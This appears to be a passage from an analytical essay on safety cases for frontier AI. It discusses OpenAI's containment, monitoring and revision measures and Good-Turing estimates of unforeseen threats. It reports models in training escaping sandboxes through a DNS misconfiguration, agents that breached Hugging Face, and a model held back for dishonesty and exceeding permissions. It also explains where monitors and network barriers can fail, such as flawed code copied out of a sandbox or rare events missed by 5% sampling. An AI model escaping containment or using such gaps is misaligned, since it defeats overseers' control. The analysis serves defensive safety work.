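The first part is alignment training, in which developers repair training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit the test environment. A model that never learns to cheat may also avoid kinds of cheating that nobody foresaw. But this depends on good behaviour in training carrying over to unfamiliar situations, and developers can test that only in situations they have thought of.

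The monitoring OpenAI describes for training runs depends more on a list of threats. Its guidelines call for monitors that miss very few cases of known types of misalignment, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Containment is the safeguard that depends least on which threat arises. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

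If the barrier holds, a model in training cannot attack a power grid, hire somebody to run an errand, copy itself to a rented server or do anything else that requires the internet, including things nobody has listed. The developer has replaced a very large number of claims about the model with one claim about a network.

Like the claim about secure weights, this one has a remainder, because somebody has to think of the ways out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, describes how a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI had missed that way out, but it built the network, can inspect every part of it, and can have a model attack the network before relying on it.

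The barrier does not stop harm that leaves by an approved route. If a model plants a weakness in useful code and an engineer copies that code out of the sandbox, the weakness gets out even though the network worked as intended.

The protection also weakens as the model becomes useful. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment and system-wide controls matter more once models gain wider access, when employees may let them use the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. At that stage, IT之家 reports, the company concentrates on stopping models from getting around security restrictions, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations, all of which are entries on a list of threats. A safety case for public release therefore can't rely much on the barrier that protected the public during training.

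OpenAI's answer is four layers of protection. If one fails, the others may prevent the harm, limit it or alert somebody in time. This design is sensible, but its benefit against unknown threats is easy to overestimate. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of threats. If their failures are independent, one threat in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose 2% of threats are of a type no designer considered, and these get past every safeguard. The share that gets through rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Tests would not reveal the difference, because the testers would also use threats that somebody had thought of.

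The safeguards therefore need to fail for different reasons. A barrier that blocks all traffic and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning have little in common, whereas two monitors trained on the same examples probably miss the same things. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that the 99.3% confidence they required of every component might be lowered if several diverse arguments supported the same claim.

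In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was not sure that the September guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead of where we are today".

### Noticing the threat and revising the case

With monitoring, the developer doesn't have to imagine a threat in advance, provided that somebody recognises it soon enough. The condition is

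time to notice + time to stop it < time until the harm becomes unacceptable.

The developer can measure how quickly it detects and stops a model. When the model got out through DNS in September, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. How long a threat takes to do serious damage depends on the threat, so nobody knows it for a threat that nobody has imagined. An influence campaign might take months. A program that copies itself between computers might take an hour, and it would keep spreading after the developer had switched off the model that wrote it.

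Goemans and colleagues record this problem as a defeater for their own novel branch and add that monitoring may not catch misuse of open models in time. Developers also can't take an open model offline once other people have copies, so Goemans and colleagues think open models may need more foresight from the start.

In October OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the July agents with its new monitors running, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI had also spent three months studying the incident by then. The replay is good evidence that the company would catch a repetition, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of threat. In July, OpenAI had not switched on its monitors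 for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the incident began, so better monitors would not have helped unless somebody had also decided to run them there.

The September escape is stronger evidence in one respect, because it was a real event that the monitors caught as it happened. But it was still a sandbox escape, which everyone at OpenAI was watching for after July.

One part of the monitoring system does not depend on knowing what to look for. The first layer consists of probes, which are small classifiers that search a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag to the next layer, where another model examines the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. If an unknown threat leaves k separate traces in the unflagged traffic, and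 each has the same independent chance of selection, the probability that the reviewer sees at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If a reviewer reads a random 5% of traces, the chance of sampling at least one trace of a threat is 5% if the threat appears in one trace, about half if it appears in 14, and 90% if it appears in 45. The reviewer must then recognise the problem, and may miss it if the behaviour looks like ordinary work. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against an unfamiliar threat that recurs, but a poor one against a threat that happens once.

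A developer that notices a new threat must also act on it, but the template's other defeater for the novel branch is that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market. OpenAI's September guidelines contain several measures that might help. According to 卜, a member of another team must look for holes in the safety case and assess the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team must respond to it. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a time limit. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause all the affected runs.

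OpenAI's conduct gives these promises some support. It halted training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its permissions. Both decisions involved some sacrifice, but neither required the company to withdraw a model that customers were already using, which is the harder decision that the template's emergency protocol requires.

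A promise to revise the safety case also does not protect against the first occurrence of a threat, and a developer that has permanently lost control of its model may have no chance to revise the case.

### Estimating the unseen from repeated reports

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much they have not yet seen from how many things they have seen only once. The Good-Turing rule takes its name from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953. Applied to threats, it says that

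P(the next report names a new threat) ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of reports so far and f₁ is the number of threats that appear in exactly one of them.

Suppose a developer has received 40 reports of people misusing its model. Fourteen concern phishing, nine malware, seven false identities and four stolen passwords. Each of the other six involves a threat that appears in no other report. The chance that the next report involves a new threat is about 6/40, or 15%.

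For 34 of the 40 reports, the same threat appears in at least one of the other 39. Each of the remaining six describes a threat found in no other report, so it would have been a surprise if it had arrived last. The next report should therefore be a surprise about six times in 40, or 15% of the time. On average this estimate is slightly too high, by less than one percentage point for 40 reports. Chance matters more with numbers this small. If two more reports had arrived and each had repeated a different one of the six threats, the estimate would have fallen to 4/42, or just under 10%.

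Unlike the other kinds of support, this rule gives the developer a figure for threats that nobody has named. But the figure is a share of reports, and the rule gives a new threat the same weight whether it is a prank or an attempt to make a weapon. A developer that needed to show that unlisted threats had less than a 0.04% chance of causing a catastrophe could not use the 15%, or any other result of the rule, as an estimate of that chance.

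The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the reports. If it put the six unusual threats under one heading, "other misuse", no category would have only one report, and the estimate would fall to zero. If it sorted the phishing reports by target company, the estimate might rise above 40%. The developer therefore has to settle its categories before it counts, and an outside reviewer should check that it did.

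Even with fixed categories, the rule assumes that each report is an independent draw from a set of threats whose frequencies stay the same. Adversaries break this assumption. If the developer blocks phishing, they will try something else, so the next report is more likely to be new than the rule predicts. They also copy one another. If somebody posts a phishing method online and 30 more reports of it arrive, the estimate drops from 15% (6/40) to about 9% (6/70), although the developer has learned nothing about the threats it hasn't seen. The most skilled attackers try to leave no sign that anyone could report, and the rule can't count a threat that is never reported, however often it occurs.

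New capabilities break the assumption more completely. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". Reports about a model at the High level are a sample of the existing pathways. A developer could collect a million of them, find that every threat had appeared many times, and calculate that the chance of a new threat was close to zero. That estimate would not apply to a successor at the Critical level, because the new pathways did not exist when people wrote the reports.

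The assumptions fit best where nobody is trying to cause harm and the system stays the same. Suppose a hospital uses one version of a model for a year and logs its mistakes, and the patients aren't trying to get past the safeguards. A low estimate would then be evidence that the hospital has seen most of the common types of error. It would be weaker evidence about a rare error that kills many people at once.

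In other cases, the rule is more useful as a warning. Suppose threats seen only once make up 6 of the 40 reports before a model update and 14 of the first 40 after it. The estimate would rise from 15% to 35%, giving the developer a reason to reopen its safety case before it understood any of the new threats.
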